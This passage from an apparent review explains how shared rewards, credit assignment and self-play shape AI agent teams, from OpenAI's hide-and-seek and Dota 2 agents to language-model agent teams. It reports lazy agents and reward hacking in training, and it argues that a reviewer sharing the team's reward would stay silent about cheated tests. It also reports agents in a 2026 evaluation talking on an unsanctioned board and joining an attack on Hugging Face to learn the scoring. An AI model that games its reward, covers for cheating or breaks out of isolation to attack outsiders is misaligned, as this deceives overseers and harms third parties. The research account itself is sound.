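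The agents often cooperated more than this reasoning predicts. When cooperation cost 1 and partners came equally from all five teams, almost every agent learned to cooperate with agents from other teams as well as its own. The researchers tried nine combinations of cost and pairing. They calculated that in eight of them, an agent that did not yet know its partner's team would do better by defecting, but the agents learned to cooperate in five.

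Radke and colleagues suggest that sharing made rewards less variable and that success with teammates taught the agents to cooperate in general. If so, the cooperation with outsiders was a by-product of how the agents learned. The reward did not encourage it, so further training could have removed it.

Another approach is to vary who shares reward with whom. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, divided agents into new groups for every episode, with random amounts of sharing. Each agent had only noisy information about these relationships, so it had to judge from the others' behaviour whether they were on its side. When Baker then tested the agents in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with no sharing, they cooperated with each other but defected more often against an opponent that always defected. This reciprocity never appeared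 when the groups shared equally and the agents knew exactly who shared with whom.

OpenAI's unsuccessful experiment with random team spirit in Dota 2 varied only how much reward five fixed teammates shared. It also gave the network the exact team spirit value, so the heroes never had to work out who their allies were.

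## Shared rewards in teams of language-model agents

OpenAI Five's heroes all ran the same network and had similar jobs, but teams of language models usually divide a task into roles. One member might plan, another write the solution, and a third check it. The members can be separate models with their own parameters, or one model with different instructions for each role. To train the team, developers run it on a task several times, score the results, and update each model on the messages it wrote.

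The simplest method is to give every member the team's score, which is the same as a team spirit of 1. Developers can also reward members for their own work, combine several kinds of reward, or estimate what each member contributed. In Zhang's survey of training for teams, 15 entries are classed as combining several kinds of reward, 10 as sharing one reward and 4 as using individual rewards. Zhang chose the entries by hand, so the counts don't show how common each approach is.

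Separate rewards can work against the team even if they add up to the team's score. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with two agents that each choose between two actions. The team earns 10 if both choose the first action, 7 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. If the designer splits the 10 equally but gives 6 of the 7 to the agent that chose the second action, then when both agents are choosing the first action, either can raise its own reward from 5 to 6 by switching, which lowers the team's reward from 10 to 7.

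| An agent's own reward | Other agent chooses first | Other agent chooses second |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses first | 5 | 1 |
| Chooses second | 6 | 0 |

When both agents choose the first action, either can raise its own reward from 5 to 6 by switching, but this lowers the team's total from 10 to 7. Splitting the 7 as 4 and 3 removes the incentive to switch. A team spirit τ of at least 0.4 also removes it, because switching then earns 6 − 2.5τ, which is at most 5. Good splits are harder to find with more agents and longer tasks, so Liu and colleagues use one joint reward.

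### One reward for the whole team

Their algorithm, Multi-Agent Group Relative Policy Optimization (MAGRPO), extends GRPO to teams. For each task, every model writes several responses to its own prompt. The trainer combines the first response from each model into one joint attempt, the second responses into another, and so on. It scores each joint attempt and calculates

A_g = R_g − (R₁ + … + R_G) / G

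Here G is the number of joint attempts and R_g is the total reward that attempt g earns from the current turn onward. Every model receives the same advantage A_g for its own response. If one attempt earns 4 and another earns 2, both models get +1 for the first and −1 for the second, even if only one model made a mistake. MAGRPO uses no learned value function and no KL penalty.

In the coding experiment, one model with 3 billion parameters wrote a helper function and another wrote the main function. The reward depended on the code's structure, its syntax and the share of tests it passed, with a bonus if the main function properly used the helper. Liu and colleagues tested the pair on HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems, and on CoopHumanEval, their own set of problems that two models can usefully divide.

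| Set-up | Tests passed, HumanEval | Tests passed, CoopHumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| One 7B model | 64.8% | 63.4% |
| One 7B model, trained with GRPO | 65.6% | 66.7% |
| Two 3B models, untrained | 42.5% | 40.1% |
| Two 3B models, MAGRPO, one turn | 61.6% | 71.2% |
| Two 3B models, MAGRPO, several turns | 68.4% | 75.0% |

Training together helped the pair a great deal. The one-turn result is the fairer comparison with a single model because, with several turns, the pair also received error messages and could correct its code. In one turn, the pair outperformed the single model only on the problems chosen for cooperation.

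Some HumanEval problems are too simple to divide, and when training on them, the bonus for using the helper favoured main functions that merely wrapped it. Kimi's bonus for parallel work could similarly encourage pointless subagents.

Liu and colleagues also trained two smaller models to write summaries together. The pair earned 94.5% of the maximum reward, compared with 36.7% for an untrained single model. But the reward measured length, shared vocabulary and the number of transition words, so a high score doesn't show that readers would prefer the summaries.

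### Estimating what each message contributed

MAGRPO penalises a good plan whenever a bad solution follows it. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, avoid this by replaying part of the team's work. Their method, C3, returns to the point just before a message, samples several alternatives, and lets the team finish the task from each one. The credit for alternative j is

A_j = Q_j − (average Q of the other alternatives)

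where Q_j is the average final reward after that alternative. This is a form of counterfactual credit that runs the alternatives instead of predicting their value with a learned function.

In the main experiment, one model wrote a plan and another wrote the solution. C3 sampled two plans for each problem and four solutions for each plan. If three of the four solutions succeed with the first plan and only one with the second, the first plan's credit is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. The failed solution under the first plan gets 0 − 1 = −1, because the other three succeeded. MAGRPO would have given the plan and the solution in that failed run the same negative advantage.

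Averaged over five training runs per method, C3 reached 82.8% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, compared with 74.5% for MAGRPO and 69.3% for MAPPO, which uses a learned value function. On the easier GSM8K problems, C3 and MAGRPO tied at 93.4%. The models could write only 512 tokens in these tests. In a second comparison with a limit of 2,048 tokens, C3 improved on the starting model by an average of 2.26 points and MAPPO by 1.17, while MAGRPO became unstable late in training. This comparison is weaker evidence because it used only one training run per method.

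C3 also generates less text. Two plans and eight solutions make ten messages, compared with sixteen for eight independent runs. Step rewards took a lot of computation for Singh and colleagues because they generated extra endings only to score the steps. C3 also trains on the solutions it uses to evaluate the plans.

C3 works less well in long chains. Chen and colleagues split the continuations of each opening message into two halves and checked whether both halves ranked the alternatives in the same order. The rank correlation was 0.64 with two agents, 0.15 with five and 0.01 with ten. With ten agents, the choice of opening message affected the result so little that there was almost nothing to rank. C3 also requires a record of everything that affects the outcome. If an agent has sent an email or changed a website, restoring the text of the conversation does not undo those actions.

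The Shapley value instead averages what an agent adds to every possible subset of the team. Suppose a planner alone solves 40% of problems, a solver alone solves 20%, and together they solve 80%. The planner adds 40 points if it comes first and 60 if it joins the solver, so its credit is the average, 50. The solver's credit is 30, and the two add up to the team's 80. A team of ten has 1,024 subsets, so exact calculation soon becomes impractical as teams grow. Chen and colleagues also point out that removing an agent measures that agent's value, not the value of a particular message.

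### The lazy-agent study

An agent that shares the team's reward can earn it without contributing. *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) studied this in ReMA, an existing two-agent system for mathematics. A "meta-thinking" agent plans and monitors the work, and a reasoning agent carries out the steps. Both use the same model with different instructions, and every turn receives the same credit for the final answer.

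After training, the reasoning agent often wrote nothing or copied its partner. In one example, the agents had to count the arrangements of the letters in ELLIPSE. The planner noticed the repeated L but missed the repeated E, and calculated 7!/2! = 2,520. The reasoning agent left its turn blank, then gave 2,520 as the final answer. The correct answer is 7!/(2! × 2!) = 1,260.

Zhang and colleagues measured idleness by blocking the model's attention to one message and recording how much its predictions for the next message changed, using KL divergence. A small change means the next agent made little use of the message. This measures influence but not quality, because a misleading message can also have a large effect.

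Before ReMA training, the planner and the reasoning agent both had substantial influence. During training, the planner's influence grew and the reasoning agent's eventually fell close to zero. Accuracy on MATH500 fell from 75.0% to 74.4%. Instructions forbidding trivial responses raised accuracy to 75.6%, but the reasoning agent still had less influence than before training.

The researchers traced part of the problem to a normalisation in the training objective. ReMA divides each attempt's contribution by its number of turns so that long conversations do not dominate training. If two attempts succeed with the same advantage, each turn has a weight of 1/2 in a two-turn attempt and 1/4 in a four-turn attempt. Training therefore reinforces choices that end the conversation early more strongly than choices that prolong it. In the first 20 training steps, attempts with a lazy agent did have fewer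 turns.

This explanation applies to successful attempts. Zhang and colleagues write that short failures also receive a smaller penalty, but in their formula, dividing by a smaller T makes the penalty per turn larger. The normalisation therefore favours laziness mainly on problems that the team can solve with one member idle.

Their remedy, Dr. MAMR, removes the division by T and changes the advantage of each step to

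A = A_outcome + 0.1 · influence + 0.1 · restart

The influence term measures how much a step changes the probability of the next message, averaged over similar steps in other attempts. The restart term applies when the reasoning agent discards its earlier work and starts over. It is positive if hiding that work makes a correct final answer more likely or a wrong one less likely.

| Average over seven maths benchmarks | 3B model | 7B model | 14B model |
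|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, GRPO | 45.7% | 55.1% | 58.1% |
| ReMA | 42.6% | 52.0% | 57.2% |
| Dr. MAMR | 48.1% | 58.4% | 62.5% |

ReMA did worse than a single agent at all three sizes. Dr. MAMR did better, and its lead grew from 2.4 to 4.4 points as the models got larger. Part of this lead may come from extra data, since Zhang and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on examples of restarting. But removing the restart feature lowered the 7B team's accuracy less than undoing either of the other two changes. On OlympiadBench, accuracy fell from 52.3% to 50.6% without restarts, to 47.9% when the division by T was restored, and to 45.3% without the influence term.

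When the researchers added scores from a process reward model (a learned judge) to ReMA, training got worse and collapsed after only 30 steps. They attribute the collapse to reward hacking.

The reasoning agent was lazy because the reward gave it no extra credit for useful work when the planner could solve the problem alone. Selfishness was not the cause. Both roles used the same parameters and received the full team reward, so neither could gain at the other's expense.

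Because training was expensive, Zhang and colleagues kept both weights at 0.1 in every experiment except the tests that removed a term. Their results therefore don't show how much individual credit is best. Neither do the results for MAGRPO, in which every agent always receives the full team reward. OpenAI's comparison of team spirit values did show this for early training in Dota 2. Zhang's survey of teams describes how to weight rewards as an unanswered question.

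### Normalisation in mixed teams

A different normalisation causes trouble when agents have different roles. Standard GRPO subtracts the average reward μ of a group of attempts and divides by its standard deviation σ. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. MAS*, show that these group-wide figures can be wrong for an agent that takes part in only some of the attempts. Apart from a small correction, they change the average squared size of agent k's updates by a factor of

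(σₖ² + (μₖ − μ)²) / σ²

where μₖ and σₖ are the average and standard deviation of the reward over the steps where agent k is active.

Suppose a team succeeds in nine of ten attempts, so μ = 0.9 and σ = 0.3. It uses its search agent once in each of two attempts, one of which fails, so μₖ = 0.5 and σₖ = 0.5. The factor is (0.25 + 0.16) / 0.09 ≈ 4.6. The search agent's advantages are +0.33 for the success and −3 for the failure, whereas using its own average and standard deviation would give +1 and −1.

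Dr. MAS makes this change. Feng and colleagues tested it on a maths team with a solver and a verifier, and on a search team in which a verifier decides whether to call a search agent or an answer agent.

| Task and model | Parameters | GRPO | Dr. MAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 4B | Shared | 56.8% | 59.0% |
| Maths, 4B | Separate | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| Maths, 8B | Shared | 57.8% | 62.3% |
| Maths, 8B | Separate | 58.1% | 60.7% |
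| Search, 3B | Shared | 34.8% | 36.7% |
| Search, 3B | Separate | 34.5% | 36.9% |
| Search, 7B | Shared | 41.5% | 42.5% |
| Search, 7B | Separate | 28.0% | 43.8% |

The last row shows the most serious failure. With standard GRPO, the team of separate 7B models learned to stop calling its search agent, which Feng and colleagues attribute to unstable updates. The team scored far below a single agent, which reached 42.1%. The paper's headline improvement of 15.2% on search is relative and comes mostly from this case. In the other search teams, the gain was between 1 and 2.4 percentage points.

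Using only each agent's own standard deviation raised the failed team's score from 28.0% to 42.9%, while using only each agent's own average raised it to 39.1%. The main problem therefore seems to have been the size of the updates. Dr. MAS does not estimate each agent's contribution, so a useful message in a failed attempt still gets a negative advantage.

Another way to adapt training to roles is to compare only messages that the same agent wrote at the same turn. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) does this and reports that accuracy on planning tasks rose from a baseline of 14–47% to 96.0–99.5%. Gains were smaller in coding (3.87–7.62%) and mathematics (9.0–17.93%). Chen and colleagues write that the method scores each message immediately with a verifier. This should suit planning puzzles such as Sudoku, where a program can easily check individual moves.

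### Kimi's frozen subagents

Kimi K2.5 avoids these problems because its subagents are frozen, so their answers are part of the environment, like results from a search engine. The subagents cannot become lazy during training, and the trainer does not have to divide credit or match update sizes between several learners. The orchestrator still has to learn which of its decisions to launch subagents helped.

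The drawback is that frozen subagents cannot learn to work better with the orchestrator, for example by writing more useful reports. A result from Feng and colleagues suggests that this may matter less than the coordinator's quality. A search team with a 7B verifier and two 3B assistants performed almost as well as a team of three 7B models and cost 41.8% less to run. But they trained the small assistants too, so the experiment doesn't show how much freezing them would have reduced performance.

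Kimi has since extended the approach. According to Zhang's survey, K2.6 can coordinate 300 subagents over 4,000 steps. OpenAI and Anthropic also offer products that run agents in parallel, but Zhang could not tell from their public documents whether the companies train these agents to coordinate.

### Loyalty to the team and harm to outsiders

Whether a shared reward encourages agents to cover for each other depends on what earns the reward. In Feng and colleagues' maths team, the verifier gains nothing by accepting a wrong answer, because the team earns its reward only if the answer is correct. Suppose a coding team earns 1 whenever its code passes the tests, and a reviewer can report cheating, which reduces the reward to 0. If the team passes by cheating, a reviewer that shares its reward earns 1 by staying silent and 0 by reporting. Rewarding the reviewer separately for accurate reports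 would remove this conflict.

The training experiments above did not test for such behaviour. They measured accuracy, tests passed and cost on tasks with nobody outside the team to deceive or harm. Their rewards also gave agents no reason to hurt outsiders, whereas OpenAI Five rewarded each hero for the other team's losses.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

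These findings do not establish that a shared reward caused the coordination. Agents with separate rewards could also benefit from reading what others had discovered about the scoring. They would have less reason to post their own discoveries, since posting mainly helps the readers, but they might do so to get useful replies. Agents trained to cooperate on other tasks might also share information out of habit, much as Radke and colleagues' agents cooperated with outsiders when their reward did not favour it. Comparing agents trained alone with agents trained in teams on the same evaluation would help distinguish these explanations.

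## How self-play produced strategies nobody programmed

OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents got no reward for touching boxes or ramps, but the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to use ramps to climb into the shelters. "Emergent" can mean that the agents were not directly rewarded for a strategy or that the designers did not foresee it, and a strategy can be emergent in one sense but not the other.

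| | Designers expected it | Designers did not expect it |
|---|---|---|
| Directly rewarded | OpenAI Five gathers gold | The racing boat circles a lagoon for points |
| Not directly rewarded | Hiders build shelters around food | Hiders trap the seekers in a corner |

The examples in the bottom row come from variants of hide-and-seek in which Baker and colleagues put food in the playing area. In one variant, hiders could eat only while hidden. The researchers wanted to see whether the hiders would build their shelters around the food, and they did. In another, seekers received a reward of 3 for each piece of food they collected, and hiders lost the same amount. Before the seekers could move, two hiders pushed them into a corner and a third fetched a long box to help shut them in. The researchers had expected the hiders to wall off as much food as possible.

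Baker and colleagues attribute the agents' progress to an autocurriculum, a sequence of increasingly hard problems that competing agents create for each other. The rules and the reward stay the same throughout training, but what an agent must do to earn the reward changes whenever its opponents improve.

### The six stages of hide-and-seek

| Stage | New behaviour | Games played so far |
|---|---|---|
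| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | Early in training |
| 2 | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place | About 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers drag ramps to the shelters and jump in | About 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the playing area and lock them | About 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers ride on top of boxes to reach the shelters | About 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock every box before building | After 380 million |

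These counts are approximate, since a separate measurement put the fourth stage at 132 million.

A ramp is of little use to a seeker while the hiders are in the open. Once the hiders shut themselves in, a seeker that uses a ramp to get over the wall earns reward for the rest of the game. The seekers still took another 75 million games to learn to use ramps, because they had to drag one to the right place and climb it before they gained anything. The hiders needed only about 10 million games to respond, probably because they had already learned to move and lock boxes.

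Baker and colleagues thought the fourth stage would be the last, because locking the ramps seemed to leave the seekers with no tools. About 270 million games later, the seekers began riding on boxes, which the simulator's movement rules unintentionally allowed.

These stages were not visible from the reward alone. The hiders' reward kept falling even after they learned to defend against box riding, because one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock every box. The researchers instead tracked how far the agents moved boxes and ramps and how many they locked.

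### What the progress depended on

Competition produced all of these stages only under some training conditions. The standard set-up used batches of 64,000 ten-step segments of play. Halving the batch size barely changed how many games the agents needed to reach the fourth stage, but training never converged with batches of 16,000 or 8,000. When the value network could not see the whole playing area, the agents never got past the third stage with the same amount of computing.

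Variety in the training games mattered too. Baker and colleagues removed it step by step:

| Agents per team | Boxes | Starting positions | Walls | Stages reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9, random shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Random | Random | 6 |
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 9, random shapes | Random | None | 4 |
| 1 | 3 to 9, random shapes | Random | None | 2 |
| 1 | 7, fixed shapes | Fixed | None | 2 |

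With random walls, even one hider and one seeker went through all six stages. Without walls, single hiders never built shelters if their boxes and starting positions were random, and instead ran away, using boxes as movable shields. Removing the walls makes the games less varied, but it also takes away something hiders can build against. A simpler version of the game suggests that having walls to build against matters. The agents still went through the first four stages in a single room with fixed walls, where only the position of the doors changed.

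Some strategies were too hard to discover even with competition. In another food variant, each piece of food disappeared when eaten and a new one appeared somewhere in a central square, so hiders needed a shelter large enough to enclose the whole square. When the square was a sixth as wide as the playing area, the hiders learned to build one after 15 billion samples of experience. They needed 45 billion when it was a fifth as wide, and when it was a quarter as wide, they ignored the food and built a small shelter for themselves.

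### Curiosity and transfer

Baker and colleagues compared competition with curiosity bonuses. The bonuses' effects depended on which situations counted as unfamiliar. Agents rewarded for new box positions moved around and pushed boxes a great deal. When the bonus also depended on the boxes' rotation and speed, or on everything the agents could observe, the agents moved the boxes much less. A curiosity method designed for complex observations did only slightly better.

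A designer who rewards curiosity has to decide which features of the world are interesting. Competition made that choice unnecessary, but the designers had already made a similar one when they picked the game. Boxes were bound to matter because they block lines of sight, which the reward depends on.

To test whether the agents had learned anything more widely useful, the researchers retrained them on five new tasks in the same simulated world. They compared these agents with others trained on curiosity and others starting from scratch.

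| Task | Result for the hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|
| Lock a box and return to the starting point | Slightly better than both |
| Lock four boxes in an order the agent must discover | Slightly better than both |
| Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Count boxes that have moved out of sight | Slightly worse than curiosity |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final level as starting from scratch, but slower to learn |

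The last result is surprising, since hiders had been building shelters for hundreds of millions of games. The researchers also tested agents from each stage of training. At locking a box and returning, agents from the sixth stage did 20% better than agents from the first. But on the two construction tasks, agents from the first stage, which had never used a tool, did about as well as later ones.

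Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents' skills were too entangled to reuse separately. The test may also have understated what the agents knew. The researchers reset the network's final layer before each task, so the agents had to relearn how to turn their knowledge into actions.

### How OpenAI Five and AlphaStar came to play

OpenAI Five's style also changed during training. According to Berner and colleagues, who summarise comments from human players, it first favoured large group fights over gathering resources for later. It often won in under 20 minutes if it got ahead early, but if its opponents avoided the early fights, it fell behind and lost games that often lasted over 45 minutes.

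Later versions put more of the team's resources into the strongest heroes. They still relied on group fights when ahead, but when behind they avoided fighting and gathered resources. The final agent played much as people do, with a few differences. Human teams usually assign heroes to parts of the map and seldom move them, but OpenAI Five constantly moved its heroes back and forth. It attacked with badly wounded heroes when the risk was worth taking, and readily used items and powerful abilities that people tend to save for a better opportunity.

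Berner and colleagues warn that the agent's style is hard to analyse rigorously and that the shaped reward probably influenced it. That influence seems clearest in the agent's willingness to use up its resources. Most rewards shrank as a match went on, so a hero that saved an ability for later would usually earn less reward from it.

The reward explains the group fights less well. Gold counted equally whether it came from killing heroes or creeps, so the reward table did not obviously favour fighting or patient gathering. The agent that OpenAI rewarded only for winning also learned to coordinate fights, though mainly late in the game.

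Fixed rewards also cannot explain why the style changed over time. Stronger opponents may have made early fights less worthwhile, as expected under an autocurriculum. But OpenAI was also raising team spirit, making the agent look further ahead and adding items to the game. Any of these changes could have favoured gathering resources and giving them to the strongest heroes.

AlphaStar went through a similar change. Before the version that reached Grandmaster, DeepMind trained one for 14 days to play a single race, the Protoss. DeepMind reported that early in training, its agents favoured "cheesy" strategies, which are risky surprise attacks in the first minutes. They later abandoned these and built stronger economies with extra workers, or sacrificed two flying units to disrupt the opponent's workers. The mix of units in their armies also kept changing. Surprise attacks work best against opponents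 that have not learned to defend, which probably explains why agents in both projects moved from early aggression to more patient play.

AlphaStar's unit choices are weaker evidence of emergence than the hiders' shelters. To add variety, DeepMind gave some agents the extra goal of building more of a particular unit. The agents also started by imitating human players. The professional player MaNa, who lost 5–0, noticed "a very human style of gameplay", as expected from that training. But TLO, another professional who lost 5–0, said the agent used strategies he had never thought of, so it had not simply copied the standard human repertoire.

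### Language models that play games

Developers have also tried to improve language models through self-play. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on three text games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a tiny version of poker) and a trading game. One model played both sides and wrote out its reasoning before each move. The only reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

The two sides of a game may not have equal chances, because moving first is an advantage in tic-tac-toe, for example. SPIRAL therefore keeps a separate baseline b for each side p of each game G, and updates it after every match:

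b(G, p) ← 0.95 · b(G, p) + 0.05 · R

The advantage is R − b(G, p), where R is the result and b(G, p) is the player's average result. If the first player averages 0.4 and the second averages −0.4, a win (R = 1) has an advantage of 0.6 when the first player wins and 1.4 when the second does.

These are average scores across eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, none of which involve playing games:

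| Model | Before | After imitating 25,000 games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

Self-play did better on average for every model than imitation, which means training on winning games that a larger model had played against itself. But the gains were large only for the three base models, which had little or no training beyond predicting text. The other two, which had already learned to follow instructions or to reason, gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. Self-play may therefore have partly drawn out abilities that ordinary training also brings out.

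The researchers also replaced self-play with fixed opponents. Against an opponent that moved at random, training collapsed. Against a fixed Gemini model, the win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but test scores improved less than with self-play. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to exploit one opponent's habits. They also report that in self-play the model won a steady 50–52% of games against a slightly older copy of itself, which they take as a sign that it was constantly challenged. That figure is weak evidence compared with the difference in test scores, because a model that had stopped improving would also win about half its games.

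Without the separate baselines, the models' written reasoning shrank from around 2,000 characters to almost nothing within about 200 training steps, and they answered with a bare move such as "bet". Their score in mathematics fell from 35% to 12%. Liu and colleagues call this "thinking collapse" and attribute it to noisy updates. Training always rewarded the correct winner, but this did not guarantee that the models would keep the skill the researchers wanted.

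*GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 29 families of games, 26 of them written by a language model. It also split training into two steps, in which a small model first imitated a larger one playing the games against itself, then improved through its own self-play. The scores below are averages over 13 tests, several of them logic puzzles, so they are not comparable with SPIRAL's.

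| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5% | 62.5% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5% | 70.3% | 73.1% |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 43.1% | 47.9% | 48.8% |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3% | 65.1% | 65.4% |

Most of the improvement came from imitating the larger model. Self-play added between 0.3 and 2.8 points.

Much of the imitation gain did not depend on games either. When the larger model demonstrated solutions to ordinary reasoning problems, Qwen3-4B-Base reached 60.8%, only 1.7 points less than with games. Mistral-Nemo did better with ordinary problems than with games, reaching 53.7%. The demonstrations had to include reasoning, because Qwen3-4B-Base fell to 28.8% when Li and colleagues trained it on the moves alone.

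### Language models that set each other problems

In another form of self-play, one model invents problems and another solves them. The problem-setter usually earns the most reward for problems that are hard but solvable, so the two are not direct opponents. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single model does both, using three kinds of programming task with answers that can be checked by running code.

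*Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) examined two models trained this way. The problems became harder during training, as an autocurriculum would predict. The trained models did better than the original ones when each had only a few attempts at a test problem. With many attempts, the original models did slightly better, though the difference was not statistically significant. This suggests that training made the models produce correct solutions more reliably without increasing the range of problems they could solve.

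Chae and colleagues offer a theoretical reason for this limit. If a model never solves a problem, it earns no reward for it, so training has nothing to reinforce. But the model may learn to solve it in steps if easier problems teach it part of the solution. The hide-and-seek agents started with random movements and would almost never have ridden a box to a shelter by chance. They learned to do so because each earlier stage had brought them closer.

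Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, tried to build such steps on purpose. They used 3,323 mathematical theorems written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. For each theorem that the solver had not yet proved, a problem-setter wrote a simpler, related one. A third model, the guide, scored how relevant and how clearly stated the new problem was. All three started as copies of the same model with 7 billion parameters. The problem-setter's reward was

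(1 − s) · g

where s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed and g is the guide's score, between 0 and 1. The problem-setter earned nothing if every attempt failed or if the problem was among the easiest 30% in its batch. Suppose the solver succeeds in two of eight attempts. A clear, relevant problem with a guide score of 0.8 earns 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, while a convoluted one with a score of 0.2 earns 0.15. Without the guide, both earn 0.75.

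When the researchers removed the guide, the problem-setter learned to write convoluted problems. Over 80% of them ended in a list of alternatives joined by "or", compared with under 10% of the original theorems, and their conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. Such a list is true if any part of it is true, which may have made it easy to write problems that were complicated but still solvable. The problem-setter produced far more solvable problems than before, but they helped the solver less with the original theorems.

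The researchers estimated that the version with the guide would eventually prove 67.1% of the theorems, and the version without it 65.5%. This 1.6-point difference is small, and they advise caution about differences below 1.1 points. Showing the problem-setter unsolved theorems mattered more. A problem-setter that never saw them and had no guide did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning.

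The full method also proved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary reinforcement learning never proved. It generated 8 million attempts rather than 4 million, but it had made steady progress on these theorems from the start. This is some evidence that easier problems can take a model past the limit that Chae and colleagues found.

After 6.3 million attempts, the small model had proved more of the theorems than a related model with 671 billion parameters. But the larger model had only four attempts at each theorem and no training on this set, so the comparison does not show that the small model had become better at mathematics.

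Self-play can also stall because the solver becomes too predictable. Chae and colleagues found that their models' outputs became less varied during training. Bailey and colleagues found that, with one common training method, the solver's attempts at a problem came to either all succeed or all fail. Neither outcome earned the problem-setter any reward, so it stopped learning. Bailey's team avoided this by training the solver only on its correct proofs of problems it solved at most half the time.

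### Whether competition can produce open-ended skill

Baker and colleagues suggest that self-play with simple rules could lead to open-ended growth in complexity if the environment is complex enough. They argue that each improvement by one side gives the other a reason to improve, so nobody has to keep inventing new tasks. Self-play can keep producing more useful skills only if there is always another counter-strategy to find, the reward reliably identifies the winner, and the skills are useful outside the game.

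Hide-and-seek did not meet the requirement for endless counter-strategies. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that its strategies are limited and that the agents would probably not get past the sixth stage. Tic-tac-toe is far more limited. Two perfect players always draw, so every result equals the baseline and they have nothing left to learn. SPIRAL's gains also levelled off in long runs, although its models were still far from perfect.

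A larger supply of games could postpone the limit. When Li and colleagues increased the number of game families from four to 23 while keeping the number of demonstrations the same, the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 59.1% to 63.5%. But every game was built on one of three templates, and the test involved only imitation, so it shows the value of variety more than of competition. Mathematics comes closer to an unlimited environment because there are always harder theorems to prove. However, a problem can be harder without teaching anything useful, as Bailey and colleagues' problem-setter shows.

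Identifying the winner is easy in a game with fixed rules, but harder when a language model writes the rules. Li and colleagues did not let their model write the code that assigns rewards. They also had a second model program each game from the same description, and rejected the game if the two versions ever gave different results. In problem-setting, Lean can check whether the solver has proved a theorem, but no program can check whether the theorem was worth setting. Bailey and colleagues relied on the guide for this, and they refined its instructions by reading the problems and looking for flaws, so human judgement still shaped the curriculum.

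Language models seem to meet the usefulness requirement better than the hide-and-seek agents did. A model trained on a great deal of text already has general ways of reasoning, and a game can strengthen these instead of building skills from nothing. Liu and colleagues had another model label the reasoning in SPIRAL's games and mathematics solutions. Late in training, SPIRAL's model worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of solutions. It calculated expected values in 78% of games but only 28% of solutions, so that habit carried over less well.

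*Stratagem* (2026) argues that models rewarded only for the final result tend to learn tricks specific to one game, and it gives extra weight to games whose reasoning looks more general. SPIRAL's results show how narrow the skill can be. Its model won 54.3% of ordinary tic-tac-toe games against a fixed Gemini model but only 27.3% on a 5 × 5 board, still more than the 17.8% achieved by imitation.

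The gains were also largest in logical reasoning, the skill closest to what the games required. For Qwen3-4B-Base, Li and colleagues' imitation stage raised logical reasoning by 28.5 points, mathematics by 13.2 and knowledge by 6.7, and self-play then helped logical reasoning most. Bailey and colleagues depended less on transfer because they tied the practice problems to the theorems they wanted the model to prove.

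## Exploits of simulators and rules in the games

The seekers that rode on boxes in hide-and-seek used a feature of the simulator that its designers had not planned. Researchers often call this an exploit, but they use the word for at least four different things.

| What the agent uses | Example |
|---|---|
| An error in the simulator | Hiders push a ramp through a solid wall |
| A flaw in the reward | StarCraft agents let an enemy recover because damaging it earns reward |
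| An unexpected strategy within the rules | Hiders trap the seekers in a corner |
| An opponent's weakness | A language model learns the habits of one fixed opponent |

Designers can respond to an unexpected strategy by repairing the simulator, rewriting the reward, or training the agent against more varied opponents, but some strategies may need no response. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' accounts, includes the case of Libratus, a program that beat top poker professionals in 2017. Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000 into a pot of $100. Professionals had associated such bets with bad players, but the bets have since become much more common in high-stakes games.

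Unexpected strategies can also persist when the reward changes. In the food game where hiders trapped the seekers, Baker and colleagues penalised hiders for going near the walls once the seekers could move. The hiders still learned the trap after about 70 billion samples of experience. Without the penalty, they learned it twice as fast, and one hider stayed in the corner with the seekers. When the penalty applied throughout the game, learning took twice as long, and the hiders stayed near the centre and pushed the seekers away with a long box.

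Dharna and colleagues distinguish flawed rewards from flawed environments, but acknowledge that the boundary is fuzzy. Both kinds of flaw appeared in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles in which a separate agent controls each unit. One version rewarded agents for damaging an enemy's health or shields. Because the shields of Protoss units grow back, the agents learned to destroy them repeatedly instead of killing the enemy. If an enemy has 100 points of health and 50 of shields, killing it immediately earns a reward of 150. Destroying its shields three times first, and letting them recover each time, earns another 150.

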